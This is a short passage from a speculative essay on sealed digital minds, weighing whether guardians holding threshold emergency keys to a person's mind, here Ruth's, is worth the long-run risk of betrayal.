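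However, emergency access is also available when there is no emergency, and Ruth may live for a very long time. With three of five shares required and new keyholders every ten years, the 0.9 percent risk of a corrupt majority grows to about 16 percent over two centuries. If her guardians betrayed her even once, someone could make a readable copy of her, which she couldn't undo, and gain the power over her that she sealed her mind to escape.

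Access to Ruth's mind would also do little for Tom. Victor wouldn't give a guardian a key, whatever the law required. A law could make machines without approved programs illegal, but inspectors can look for those without reading anyone's thoughts. So the reason to let someone into a sealed mind has to be the good of the person inside. It makes sense to let that person decide, among people they trust, before anyone seals the home. Someone with a history of severe illness might reasonably give five friends a full emergency key. Ruth might allow only a weekly answer about seizures and accept the risk that something else goes wrong.
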